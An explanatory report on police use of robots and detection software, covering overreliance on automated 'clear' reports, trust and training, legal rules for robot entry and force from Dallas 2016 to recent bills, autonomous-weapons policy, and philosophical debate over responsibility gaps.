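Software can explain a result by highlighting part of an image or giving reasons in words. People often take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent and rely on it more, even though explanations are meant to help them notice bad reasoning.

Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how easy it is to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Checking "No human shape detected" takes as much effort as the task itself, because the operator would have to search the whole video again. A still image with the unseen areas shaded would take less effort to check, because the operator could compare it with the room at a glance.

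In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 serving Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system. Explaining the recommendations did not affect the officers' trust. They followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, which protects them from bad advice only when that judgement is sound. An operator who already thinks a room is empty would readily accept a false report that it is clear. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, explanations that combined text and images raised the trust of 12 retired Dutch police officers without improving their decisions.

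Clinicians have not done much better. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomised trial in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, apparently describing the same trial, adds that explanations did not fully restore their accuracy. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, expert dermatologists did no better with explanations than with AI advice alone.

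### Practising with a robot that fails

In failure training, an instructor plants errors in an exercise without saying where. For example, the map might mark a room clear although a role player is lying behind the bed, or the video might freeze and leave an old image on the screen. Afterwards, the instructor shows the trainees which reports were wrong and what they could have noticed. This takes up training days but does not lengthen a real search.

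Ordinary demonstrations may instead encourage misplaced trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. All the radiologists started with the 10 correct suggestions, so we cannot tell from the study how much this contributed to the drop. Still, a reseller's course in which the robot finds every role player would give officers a similarly flawless first impression.

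There is little direct evidence that exposing people to failures in training corrects misplaced trust. The sepsis paper recommends an independent first assessment and simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, but tests neither. Merely seeing a failure had little effect in the smoke experiment but a large effect in the online mazes, so training could have no effect, or it could lead officers to ignore good reports.

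If only 0.6% of "clear" reports are wrong, as in the easier room calculation, trainees would search about 160 such rooms to meet one error, so instructors have to plant errors far more often than that. But trainees who find every third report wrong may decide that the robot is useless. It seems sensible to tell them the real error rate, include plenty of correct alarms, and concentrate the failures where the robot actually has trouble, such as behind furniture, so that they learn to check those places rather than distrust the robot everywhere.

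### Enough trust for the task

Much of the research on trust in robots concerns how to repair it after a mistake. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on simulated construction tasks in a laboratory. After failing, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This recovered 44% of the lost trust when the task was delivering materials and 38% when it was gathering information. The recovery came mostly from people's ratings of the robot's communication, and less from their ratings of its competence. This is worrying for officers, because an apology can restore their trust in a robot whose camera is still faulty.

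Webb and Hunt argue in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (July 2026) that emergency teams should manage trust throughout a mission instead of waiting to repair it. They aim for "satisficing" trust, or trust that is good enough for the task at hand. A slow robot mapping an empty building needs little trust, while an unreliable drone flying near civilians may never earn as much as it needs.

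If people trust the robot too little, the team can try to build trust, or it can give a person more control so the work depends less on trust. For example, an operator who doubts the robot's route can steer the robot himself. If people trust the robot too much, a warning about its limits can lower their trust.

Before a mission, the team would survey its members on how much they trust the robot, teach them how it makes decisions, and write down which tasks it may do alone and when a person must take over. During the mission, software would estimate trust from signs such as how often people intervene, how close they stand to the robot and where they look. Afterwards, the team would compare these estimates with what people did and use simulations to test whether another response would have worked better.

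The main experimental support comes from an earlier study by the same group, in which 22 participants each worked with two robots in a space of about 200 square metres and the researchers deliberately interrupted communications. One participant said of the robot that had not come to help, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Changes in participants' trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most.

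A correlation in 22 people does not show that software could detect a loss of trust in time to act on it, or that acting on it would prevent an injury. Webb and Hunt acknowledge that the proposed measures need more research and that teams assembled in an emergency could not use all of them. The signs of trust are also ambiguous, because an operator who stops intervening may trust the robot or may be busy talking on the radio.

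A team can also trust a robot enough to follow it even when that trust is not justified, and may end up in the wrong room. The written plan for when people take control is the most useful part of the proposal for a police department, and it does not require measuring trust.

### A better "clear" report

In the invented house search, the operator would look round the back bedroom and give his own assessment before the software's result appeared. The radio report would then be something like "Back bedroom, nobody in view. Not seen: behind the bed, inside the wardrobe." Nobody would call the room "clear" yet, because someone could still be in the places not seen.

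The officer at the door now knows where a man could be. She or a colleague checks behind the bed another way, such as with a pole camera through the window, and the robot's arm opens the wardrobe. Driving the robot round the bed would also help by changing what its camera can see, but that check would still depend on the same camera and software. If they cannot check a space, the officer treats it as occupied.

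Before ordering the entry, the supervisor states on the recorded radio channel what remains unchecked and why she is going ahead: "Wardrobe not checked, entering now, lodger calling for help." Saying this forces her to notice the gap, and it gives a later reviewer her reasons as they stood at the time. (It would also be some evidence that a person really oversaw the software, as EU law will require for high-risk systems.)

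Suppose the operator's own reading takes 10 seconds, listing the gaps takes 5, checking them takes 45 and recording the decision takes 5. That is 65 seconds a room, or 13 minutes for twelve rooms. If the gunman is alone and cannot leave, a 13-minute delay does little harm. If someone is bleeding in the kitchen, the supervisor might order full checks only for the rooms that officers must pass to get there.

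### What would show that training works

Only three of the studies above included serving police, soldiers or retired officers, and those participants all responded to material on a screen. Most of the evidence that a machine's advice can mislead experts comes from clinicians, and the clearest evidence that it helps to make a judgment before seeing the advice comes from online workers looking at food. The West Point comparison is not enough to establish whether training helps.

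A convincing trial would randomly assign teams of serving officers to their usual training or to failure training, then send both groups through unfamiliar houses with a real robot and hidden role players. Only the assessors would know which of the robot's reports were wrong. They would count the wrong "clears" each team accepted and the correct reports it rejected, and record how many minutes it took. They would repeat the test six months later to see whether any effect lasted.

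If teams with the usual training accept 20% of wrong "clear" reports and failure training halves that rate, researchers would need about 200 wrong reports in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if each team faced several, because one team's decisions tend to be similar. Exercises can supply that many. In real operations, if 0.6% of "clear" reports were wrong, researchers would need about 33,000 reports in each group to get 200 wrong ones, so no single department could measure the effect from its own results.

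Results from real operations still matter, because officers may behave differently when the danger is real. Departments could introduce the training at randomly chosen times and pool their records of every room the robot searched, what it reported, what officers did next and who was inside. If trained teams made fewer errors per hundred searches without rejecting more correct alarms, that would be good evidence that the training worked, whereas officers' reports that they trusted the robot more or less would not be.

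## Who may authorise a robot to enter a home or use force

In the invented house search, the supervisor ordered the robot in, then ordered the officer in after it. Neither order gave anyone permission to shoot, and the officer fired on her own judgement when she met the man behind the bed. Entering a home and using force need separate permission. A robot makes it easy to confuse the two, because the machine sent in to look round may also carry something that can hurt a person. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) lists four police uses for robots: first response, use of force, law enforcement and proactive policing. The same robot could go from first response to use of force within a minute.

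### The chain of permission

Someone at the scene, often the SWAT leader or a bomb technician, requests the robot. A person with authority then approves or refuses the request based on the information available. Any approval should limit where the robot may go and what it may do there, and someone has to keep the power to call it off.

In the invented search, the SWAT leader asks for the robot. Before agreeing, the supervisor needs to know what legal ground the police have for going in, who else might be inside, and what the robot is carrying. The last question is easy to forget, but if the robot came from the bomb squad with a disruptor still on its arm, she would be sending a gun into the house. Suppose it carries only a camera, and she approves a search of the ground floor. She tells the operator not to touch anyone with the robot and says that either of them can stop the search at any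 time.

An operator can call a robot off only while the communication link between them works. Losing the link to a camera robot is mostly a nuisance, because the robot can hold its position. If a robot carries explosives, the charge should require a fresh signal from a person to detonate, so that it doesn't explode when the link fails.

Los Angeles planned to require approval from a deputy chief, who is less caught up in the chase than a supervisor at the scene but may know only what people say over the phone. It seems reasonable to let the supervisor approve a camera search and to leave the authorisation of force to someone more senior, provided that person can see the robot's video.

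### Entering and searching a home

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court generally requires police to get a warrant from a judge before they enter a home. The main exceptions are consent from someone who lives there, hot pursuit of a fleeing suspect, and an emergency. In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the Court allowed officers to enter without a warrant when they have an objectively reasonable basis for believing that someone inside is seriously hurt or about to be.

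Sending a machine instead of a person does not avoid this requirement. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a heat-sensing camera at a house from outside, and the Court held that this was a search even though nobody had gone in. A robot filming inside a bedroom is more clearly a search, though the Court does not seem to have ruled on such a case.

The police in the hypothetical search probably need no warrant, because they are chasing an armed man. If he had gone home the day before and nobody was in danger, they would need one, with or without a robot. A warrant to find a man covers only places where he could be, so the robot's arm may open a wardrobe but not a desk drawer. Once the man has surrendered and officers have checked that nobody else is hurt or hiding, the emergency is over, and they would need a warrant to send the robot back in to look for evidence.

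Officers think hard before walking into a house where somebody may shoot them. Sending a robot removes that practical restraint, because the department loses only money if the robot is destroyed. Police may therefore enter more homes than before, even if the law does not change.

### The legal test for force

Under *Graham v. Connor* (1989), any force police use must be objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, without hindsight. Courts consider how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he was resisting or trying to escape. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) had already limited deadly force against people who run away. Police need probable cause to believe the person threatens death or serious injury, and they must give a warning where feasible.

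Some lower courts used to consider only the moment of danger just before an officer fired. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) and told courts to look at everything that led up to the shot. This could matter a great deal for robots, because somebody has to attach the weapon and drive the robot towards the suspect minutes before anyone uses the weapon.

These are minimum standards, and states can set stricter ones. California, for example, allows deadly force only when an officer reasonably believes it is necessary. The same tests apply whether the officer uses a pistol or a robot.

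### Dallas, July 2016

On the evening of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, an army reserve veteran, opened fire on police at a protest march in Dallas, killing five officers and wounding several others. Police cornered him in a community college building, and negotiators talked to him for about two hours. He said he wanted to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs.

The police chief, David Brown, asked his SWAT team for a plan, which he said they improvised in 15 to 20 minutes. They fixed about a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, to the arm of a bomb disposal robot, drove it towards Johnson by remote control and set off the charge, which killed him. Software made none of the decisions. Har and Lauer (2022) reported in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* that no police force had killed a suspect with a robot before this.

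Brown, the person with the most authority, approved the plan himself. He later said that he had asked how much explosive the team would use, told them not to bring the building down, and given no other guidance. But the limits he set concerned the building, and the team had no tested procedure to follow. Brown publicly defended the decision, saying that the other options would have put officers in grave danger and that he would do the same again.

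The main legal review came from a Dallas County grand jury, which in January 2018 declined to indict any officer over the killing. A grand jury decides only whether there is enough evidence to prosecute, so its decision set no rules for later sieges. No court seems to have ruled on whether the killing met the constitutional test.

It probably did. Johnson had just killed five people, was still armed and said he would kill more. It is less clear how immediate the threat was, since police had him cornered and had already negotiated with him for two hours. Waiting was a real alternative if the officers nearby could have pulled back and held their positions, but it was much riskier if he could still have shot someone from where he was or really had planted bombs.

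### San Francisco changes its mind

California requires police to get approval from local elected officials for military-style equipment, including some robots. San Francisco's police therefore had to ask in advance for a power that Dallas had improvised. Their draft policy allowed deadly force by robot when the risk to life was imminent and outweighed any other force option. (It is hard to see how a risk can outweigh an option, and an officer reading this at a siege would have to guess what it meant.)

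On 29 November 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors approved an amended version by eight votes to three. It required officers to first try other tactics or conclude that they would not work, and only a few high-ranking officers could give permission. A police spokesman, quoted in The New Civil Rights Movement's *'ARE YOU KIDDING?!'*, said the department had no specific plan for lethal robots and that using one would be "a rare and exceptional circumstance". Tifanei Moyer, a civil rights lawyer, objected that the city was debating whether police could execute people without a trial.

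A week after the vote, following protests, the board reversed itself and sent the question back to committee. Gizmodo attributed the reversal to "fierce public backlash". Many people objected to the power itself, however senior the official who had to approve its use. The board had not found a flaw in the chain of approval, which was stricter than the one in Dallas.

### A magnet and a knife

In the Sacramento case of June 2026, sheriff's deputies used a robot much more gently. A man with a knife was hiding in a cluttered house and did not answer negotiators. The deputies flew a drone inside, found him in a corner of the garage and used a strong magnet on the drone to pull the knife out of his hand. Bindman reports in *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home* that the man appeared to be unconscious and that the sheriff's office called the operation a "nationwide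 first".

The account comes from the sheriff's own Instagram post, which does not identify who approved the manoeuvre. Deputies had presumably sent the drone in to find the man, and somebody then had to decide that it could also take the knife from him. Taking the knife was at least a seizure of property. If the man had been awake and held on, or if the blade had cut him, it would have looked much more like force against a person.

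Still, it is a good example of a robot making force less likely. Without the robot, deputies would probably have walked up to a sleeping man who had a knife, and one of them might have shot him if he had woken suddenly.

### Does distance weaken the case for force?

An officer at a bedroom door can justify shooting by the danger to herself. On this view, remote lethal force lacks that most obvious justification because the operator is safe in a van. Nobody had to shoot back, for example, when the man in Barnstable shot the robot dog. The operator should instead back the robot away, wait or keep talking.

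Critics also doubt that people judge well from a distance. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that drafts model rules for police, warns of "dehumanization", meaning that officers may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against someone in front of them. Eleni Manis of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, says in CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* that officers making such decisions remotely "may not appreciate the gravity of what they're doing". The Policing Project also warns that weapons could misfire or that someone could hack the system.

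The warning about screens is plausible, but distance could also have the opposite effect, because an operator who is not afraid has less reason to panic. The operator's limited view is a more certain problem. In the hypothetical search, the camera missed a man behind the bed, and it could just as easily miss the lodger in the hallway behind him.

The best counterargument is that danger to others also counts under the law. If the robot's camera shows the man pointing his gun at the lodger, the operator's safety is irrelevant, because the lodger is in the same danger whether the nearest police officer is at the door or a kilometre away.

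The hard cases are those where officers are in danger only if they are sent in. Brown's argument relied partly on this kind of danger, since he compared the robot with options that would expose his officers. If nobody is trapped with the gunman and he cannot hit anyone from where he is, police can avoid that danger by staying out, and the threat is not immediate in the ordinary sense. But if a wounded person is bleeding in the next room, that person may die if police stay out. A supervisor asked to approve force should therefore find out who will be in danger over the next ten minutes if police do nothing. Danger that officers would face only by going in should not be enough to justify approval.

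### What the rules allow

The Policing Project wants lawmakers, instead of police departments, to decide what police may use robots for. Human operators should decide where a robot goes and how it interacts with people, although the robot may avoid obstacles by itself. The system should automatically log the operators' commands. If software suggests sending the robot somewhere, a person must still decide whether to send it. Anyone who talks to the public through the robot should first give their name and agency.

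The model rules also require vendors to be able to disable robots that an agency uses unlawfully. This outside check is sensible when an agency keeps breaking the rules, but dangerous if a vendor disables a robot during a rescue, so a law should specify when vendors may act.

Ohio's House Bill 251, which Governor Mike DeWine signed in 2026, covers only drones. According to McGowan's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions*, police need a warrant to fly a drone into a home, or to observe the inside of one, whenever they would need a warrant to search it in person. The law prohibits drones armed with lethal weapons. That wording seems to allow drones armed with tear gas or a stun weapon, and the law would not cover a ground robot with a gun.

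The Ohio exceptions are broad. Police need no warrant to respond to emergencies. They also need none to observe anything visible to the naked eye from navigable airspace, which Gary Daniels of the ACLU of Ohio, a civil liberties group, called "a blank check". Another exception covers patrols within 50 miles of a national border. Ohio's border with Canada runs through Lake Erie, so that area includes Cleveland and Toledo.

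The Massachusetts House of Representatives' H.5444, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), is a more detailed proposal. It would criminalise the manufacture, sale, ownership or operation by anyone of a robot fitted with a weapon, defined to include tear gas and rubber bullets. A first offence would carry at least 18 months in custody. Using any robot to restrain someone would also be a crime, including for police.

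Police could still use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A robot could therefore blow open a door to reach a hostage, but it could not lawfully do what the Dallas robot did. The Sacramento magnet would probably be legal, because it was not designed to injure people and did not restrain the man.

The weak point of H.5444 is that its warrant and reporting rules apply only to robots carrying a weapon or a disruptor. Police could search a house with an unarmed robot dog like the one in Barnstable without reporting it, although the Fourth Amendment would still apply. An earlier version, as the ACLU of Massachusetts described it, would have required a warrant to send any robot onto private property, except in an emergency.

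H.5444 has not become law, as far as the public record shows. The House passed it on 20 May 2026 with one vote against, and it went to the Senate Ways and Means Committee the next day, according to LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026). It had moved no further by 2 September, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. The formal session was due to end on 31 July, which a law-firm summary on Mondaq treated as the bill's likely deadline. The Senate can still pass bills in informal sessions, but a single objection can block a bill there.

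| | Policing Project (model rules) | Ohio HB 251 (law) | Massachusetts H.5444 (passed by the House only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Lawmakers set the permitted uses; human operators direct the robot | A judge, if an in-person search would need a warrant | A judge, if the robot is armed and an officer would need a warrant |
| What it bans | Uses that lawmakers have not authorised | Drones with lethal weapons | Armed robots; using any robot to threaten, harass or restrain |
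| What it exempts | Steering around obstacles needs no human decision | Emergencies, disasters, crashes, crime scenes, border patrols, threat checks before large events, naked-eye observation | Bomb disposal, destroying property to save a life, the military, projects with a waiver |
| What police must report | Each deployment: the incident, how they used the robot, the data it collected, the outcome | Surveillance and flight data are public records, with exceptions | Each use of a robot with a weapon or disruptor, every quarter |

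Neither the Ohio law, as McGowan describes it, nor the Massachusetts bill names a police rank that must approve a deployment. A judge may decide whether the robot can enter, but the department decides who gives the order. San Francisco's short-lived policy did specify which ranks could approve a deployment.

New York City's police already have a policy against arming robots. Councilmember Jennifer Gutierrez wants to make that policy law and to ban any use of a robot that is likely to injure someone. Her bill would not apply to drones, CBS News reported.

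The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) does not want police to arm any robot, remotely controlled or autonomous, with either bullets or tear gas. In June 2026 it added that cities should not buy armed drones or robots, and that rules should keep multi-purpose machines from causing harm. It was reacting partly to a podcast in which the chief executive of Skydio, a leading supplier of police drones, sounded more open than before to arming the company's drones in some contexts. Boston Dynamics and five other companies pledged in 2022 not to weaponise their robots, but the pledge is voluntary.

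EFF returned to the subject after the UN weapons talks of November 2026. Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that many American lawmakers and residents were realising that no laws protected them from armed police drones and robots. That is fair for places with neither a state law nor a city policy, but too broad for Ohio, which now bans lethal drones.

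### The case for emergency exceptions

Police and their supporters reply that a total ban would apply even when someone is killing people in a place that officers cannot reach alive but a bomb squad robot might. Governor Gavin Newsom took a similar view in September 2024, when he vetoed a California bill on armed robots that both chambers had passed unanimously. According to Mondaq, he thought the bill would prevent beneficial police uses and limit the use of force by robot in certain circumstances.

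EFF responds by warning of "mission creep", in which equipment that police acquire for extreme cases tends to be used in ordinary ones, and cites military-grade Predator drones flying over protests. This fear is reasonable for robots that come with weapons attached, but less convincing for robots fitted with improvised weapons, because American police do not seem to have killed anyone else with a robot in the decade since Dallas.

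Dallas also shows that an emergency can leave time for rules. The police spent about two hours negotiating and another 15 to 20 minutes devising the plan, and then had to drive the robot into position. Deploying a robot with explosives is slow, so a senior officer would have had time to confirm who was in danger, whether anyone else was behind the wall, and what would happen if the police waited. If a state keeps an emergency exception, it could require those answers on a recorded channel before anyone arms the charge.

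The Policing Project argues that having no rules hurts supporters of armed robots as well as opponents. One botched attempt could cause a backlash that makes police lose armed robots, and perhaps also the unarmed ones they use for search and rescue.

### The Pentagon's directive

The US military has had written rules on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. By these definitions, the Dallas robot was not autonomous.

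The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles are exempt. Police have no comparable requirements, and in Dallas the SWAT team designed the weapon and used it on the same night.

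The US military's directive on autonomous weapons also sets limits. Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026), in a letter to the defence secretary, described it as a safeguard that keeps the weapons within a geographic area and allows people to terminate their use. Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

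The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without such approval. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", which overstates what it requires. When the 2023 version came out, Breaking Defense quoted a remark that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

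The directive may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version. In his letter, Gallego expressed concern that a rushed update could shorten weapons testing or make commanders less able to exercise judgement over force.

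### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. Government experts have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

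About 100 countries wanted binding rules on killer robots fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier.

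The talks concerned weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. A person may make all of those decisions for a remotely operated drone, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, so a treaty on autonomous weapons need not cover the kind of robot that police used in Dallas. The convention also applies to armed conflicts and excludes riots and similar internal disturbances. Even if the experts produce a binding treaty by 2028, an American police department that wants to arm a robot will still answer mainly to the Constitution, its state legislature and its city council.

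## Who is morally responsible when the team causes harm

Rules on who may send in a robot or approve force do not settle who deserves blame when a decision turns out badly. In the hypothetical house search, which ended with a lodger shot, the operator, the supervisor and the officer can each blame someone else, and all three can blame the software that marked the bedroom clear.

Some philosophers think a machine could cause harm for which no person can fairly be blamed, because everyone involved could have a good excuse. They call this a responsibility gap. Most of them have self-driving cars or autonomous weapons in mind, so their argument needs care when applied to robots that people mostly drive by remote control.

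### The argument for a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias put forward the argument in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied a version of it to autonomous weapons in 2007. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, sets out the general form, which comes to this:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning machine acts by itself, its behaviour can escape the control and foresight of everyone who built or used it.
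3. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
4. So nobody deserves blame, even though it seems that somebody should.

The last clause matters because people aren't troubled that nobody deserves blame for a lightning strike. Köhler's example is a weapon that does something we would call a war crime if a soldier did it.

Learning matters because an ordinary program follows a procedure that a programmer wrote, while a learning program uses data to change its own procedure. In the house search, the software company would have trained its program on many pictures of people. Nobody wrote a rule telling it to overlook a man behind a bed, and reading the code would not reveal one.

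Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, describes how Sparrow rules out each candidate for responsibility when an autonomous weapon causes harm. The programmers cannot fully predict or control what the weapon will do, and the commanding officers' orders do not fully determine it. The weapon acts for reasons of its own, but it cannot suffer from punishment, so Sparrow thinks it makes no sense to hold it responsible.

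### Testing the argument on the house search

Blame seems to require some control and some foresight, but it is less clear how detailed the foresight has to be. Nobody could have predicted that the software would miss this man in this room. But if the company knew that its program missed 40% of people who hide, anyone it told could foresee that an officer would eventually walk into a room marked "clear" and find somebody. In ten searches with one person hiding in each, the chance that the software misses at least one of them is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or over 99%.

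Nyholm makes a similar point about a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm. Its owner cannot predict or control what it will do, but if they know this and switch it on anyway, we can sensibly hold them responsible for the result.

People can still fail to foresee harm. Suppose the software missed 5% of hiding people in careful tests, and an overnight update raised this to 40% through a fault that the company's thorough checks did not catch. That would be close to a real gap in responsibility. A company that releases updates without retesting them on hiding people would not have this excuse, and neither would a department that never asked whether the company retested them.

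The claim that nobody controls the machine fits the house search poorly. The software put a label on a map. It did not steer the robot, order the entry or fire the gun, and three people made decisions between that label and the lodger's wound. The argument is much stronger for the weapons Sparrow was writing about than for a police robot dog, because those weapons select and attack their own targets with no such decisions in between.

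The three people could check the software's label only against the software's own video, so they were not three separate safeguards. A person who decides without an independent check has only limited control.

The claim that the machine cannot deserve blame is the hardest to dispute, at least for current machines. The department could delete the program or have the company retrain it, but that would be repair rather than punishment. Nyholm says that a responsible agent can understand criticism and respond by defending or changing its conduct. Retraining changes the software without the software understanding any criticism.

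Even if all of this is right, somebody may still deserve blame for a bad decision made earlier. A drunk driver who passes out at the wheel has no control over the car when it hits a pedestrian, but we blame him for driving drunk. Similarly, even if the operator had no means of detecting the man, the chief may deserve blame for buying the software without asking how often it misses people.

Sometimes nobody is to blame. Suppose the company tested its software honestly, the department trained its staff well, the operator said he could not see behind the bed, and the supervisor ordered the entry because someone inside was bleeding. The lodger could still get shot. A human scout with a mirror could have missed the same man, so the problem is not unique to machines.

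People may still want to punish somebody even when no one is a suitable target, which John Danaher, whose work Nyholm discusses, calls a "retribution gap." A department under that pressure could easily punish the wrong person.

### Partner, instrument or police dog

Nyholm's main reply is that the gap argument wrongly assumes the robot acts alone. He grants that a robot can pursue goals and follow rules, but says people set those goals and supervise it. He compares this to a parent who tells a small child to rake leaves. The child may do most of the work, but the parent initiated it, is watching, and can step in. If an adult gets a child to hold the gun in a bank robbery, we hold the adult responsible.

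Nyholm sees military robots in the same way. Commanders set the robot's goals and stop using it if it performs badly, and engineers change its software when the commanders are unhappy with it. He thinks the serious question is which of these people bears the most responsibility, and he does not claim to settle it. He says a genuine responsibility gap might arise if a robot magically appeared on a battlefield and joined the fighting. He also accepts that there could be gaps if people lost control of a robot and could not stop it.

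Köhler agrees that people supervise these machines but denies that they collaborate with them. He thinks we should treat the robot as an instrument, the way people can use an animal as one. For police, the obvious comparison is a dog. A handler cannot predict every bite, and the dog makes many of its own decisions. But if the handler releases it into a house and it bites a lodger, we ask whether he should have released it. He would still have to answer for that decision if he called the dog his partner, as handlers often do.

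Both views hold people responsible, so it makes little difference to the lodger which is right, but they may hold different people responsible. Treating the robot as an instrument draws attention to whoever was using it, while Nyholm's view gives more weight to the engineers who monitor and update it. He illustrates this with two crashes from 2016. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, Google admitted it bore "some responsibility". When a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a truck and the man in the car was killed, Tesla said its customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks Tesla's position makes sense if the driver is actively supervising the car, but that responsibility lies mainly with the engineers if they are the ones watching how it drives.

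"Actively supervising" can mean very little. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whom Nyholm criticises on other points, argue that accidents with automated cars will be so rare that it would be unfair to expect drivers to stay alert enough to prevent them. Endsley's research on automation supports this concern. An operator who has watched the software get 99 rooms right does not watch it as closely as a parent watches a child with a rake. Calling the operator a supervisor does not provide the attention or information that Nyholm's argument relies on.

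### Can a robot do an officer's job?

People often describe an officer and a robot as a team, which suggests that they act together and might share the blame. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, examines whether this is more than a figure of speech. On his account, two men who lift a piano onto a truck perform a joint action because:

- each of them lifts on purpose;
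- each lifts because he believes the other is lifting too;
- both of them want the piano on the truck;
- each correctly believes all this about the other, and knows that the belief is mutual.

The officer at the bedroom door meets her half of these conditions. She goes in because she believes the robot has been through the room, and she wants to end the siege without anyone getting hurt. The robot has no such aim and no beliefs about her, and it would search the room the same way if she were not there. Miller concludes that robots can perform simple tasks that resemble joint action but are not strictly joint action. Robots can succeed or fail at a task only in the sense that a car's brakes can.

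Miller also argues that existing robots and their near successors cannot hold a role such as police officer, because they cannot recognise moral considerations. He separates organisations, which need only a shared purpose, from institutions, which serve a good such as community security. A role in an institution carries moral rights and duties. A police officer has a right to arrest offenders, which comes partly from the security that arrests provide, and a duty not to take innocent life. The role also requires judging whether an end justifies the means. Robots can still, he says, carry out tasks for people who hold such roles.

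If a second officer had searched the back bedroom, he would have had a duty to tell his colleague that he had not looked behind the bed. A robot can search in his place but cannot take on that duty. A department that replaces officers with robots therefore needs to tell someone else, presumably the operator, that the duty is now theirs.

*Robot rights in joint action* (2022) defends nearly the opposite view. It argues that people acting together can justifiably criticise each other only if each was entitled to do some things and not others. We talk about robots in much the same way, so the paper concludes that we have reason to think even robots without feelings can have entitlements in a shared task. An operator who complains that the robot "should have" flagged the bed does talk this way, but we also say that a parachute should have opened, and we don't mean that it had a duty to. Even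 if the robot had duties in some thin sense, it could not regret neglecting them, and the operator would be no less to blame for his own part.

### Blaming the decision to deploy

Others place responsibility on whoever decided to use the machine. They argue that a person who deploys a robot knowing it is unpredictable accepts the risk of what it does. This view is appealing in police work because people often make that decision in calmer conditions than any that follow. A police chief could take months to decide whether to buy the software, far longer than the instant an officer has to decide whether to shoot.

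But luck creates the most difficulty at deployment. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin point out that everyone who uses an automated car imposes the same kind of risk, so those whose cars hurt somebody differ from the rest only in being unlucky. They propose that all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. Suppose 100 police chiefs buy the same software without asking for its miss rate, and one department's use of it leads to a lodger being shot. That chief's decision seems no worse than the other 99 chiefs' decisions, and all 100 deserve criticism for not asking.

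A shared fund could pay the lodger, but it would not show what went wrong. Blaming one careless individual would not show it either if the failure lay in how the department was organised. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* uses the example of Britain's infected blood scandal, in which health workers gave patients contaminated products. Many people made mistakes in licensing, procurement, risk assessment and later investigation, and many of them should answer for their part. But holding only individuals responsible risks missing what the official report called "systemic" failure.

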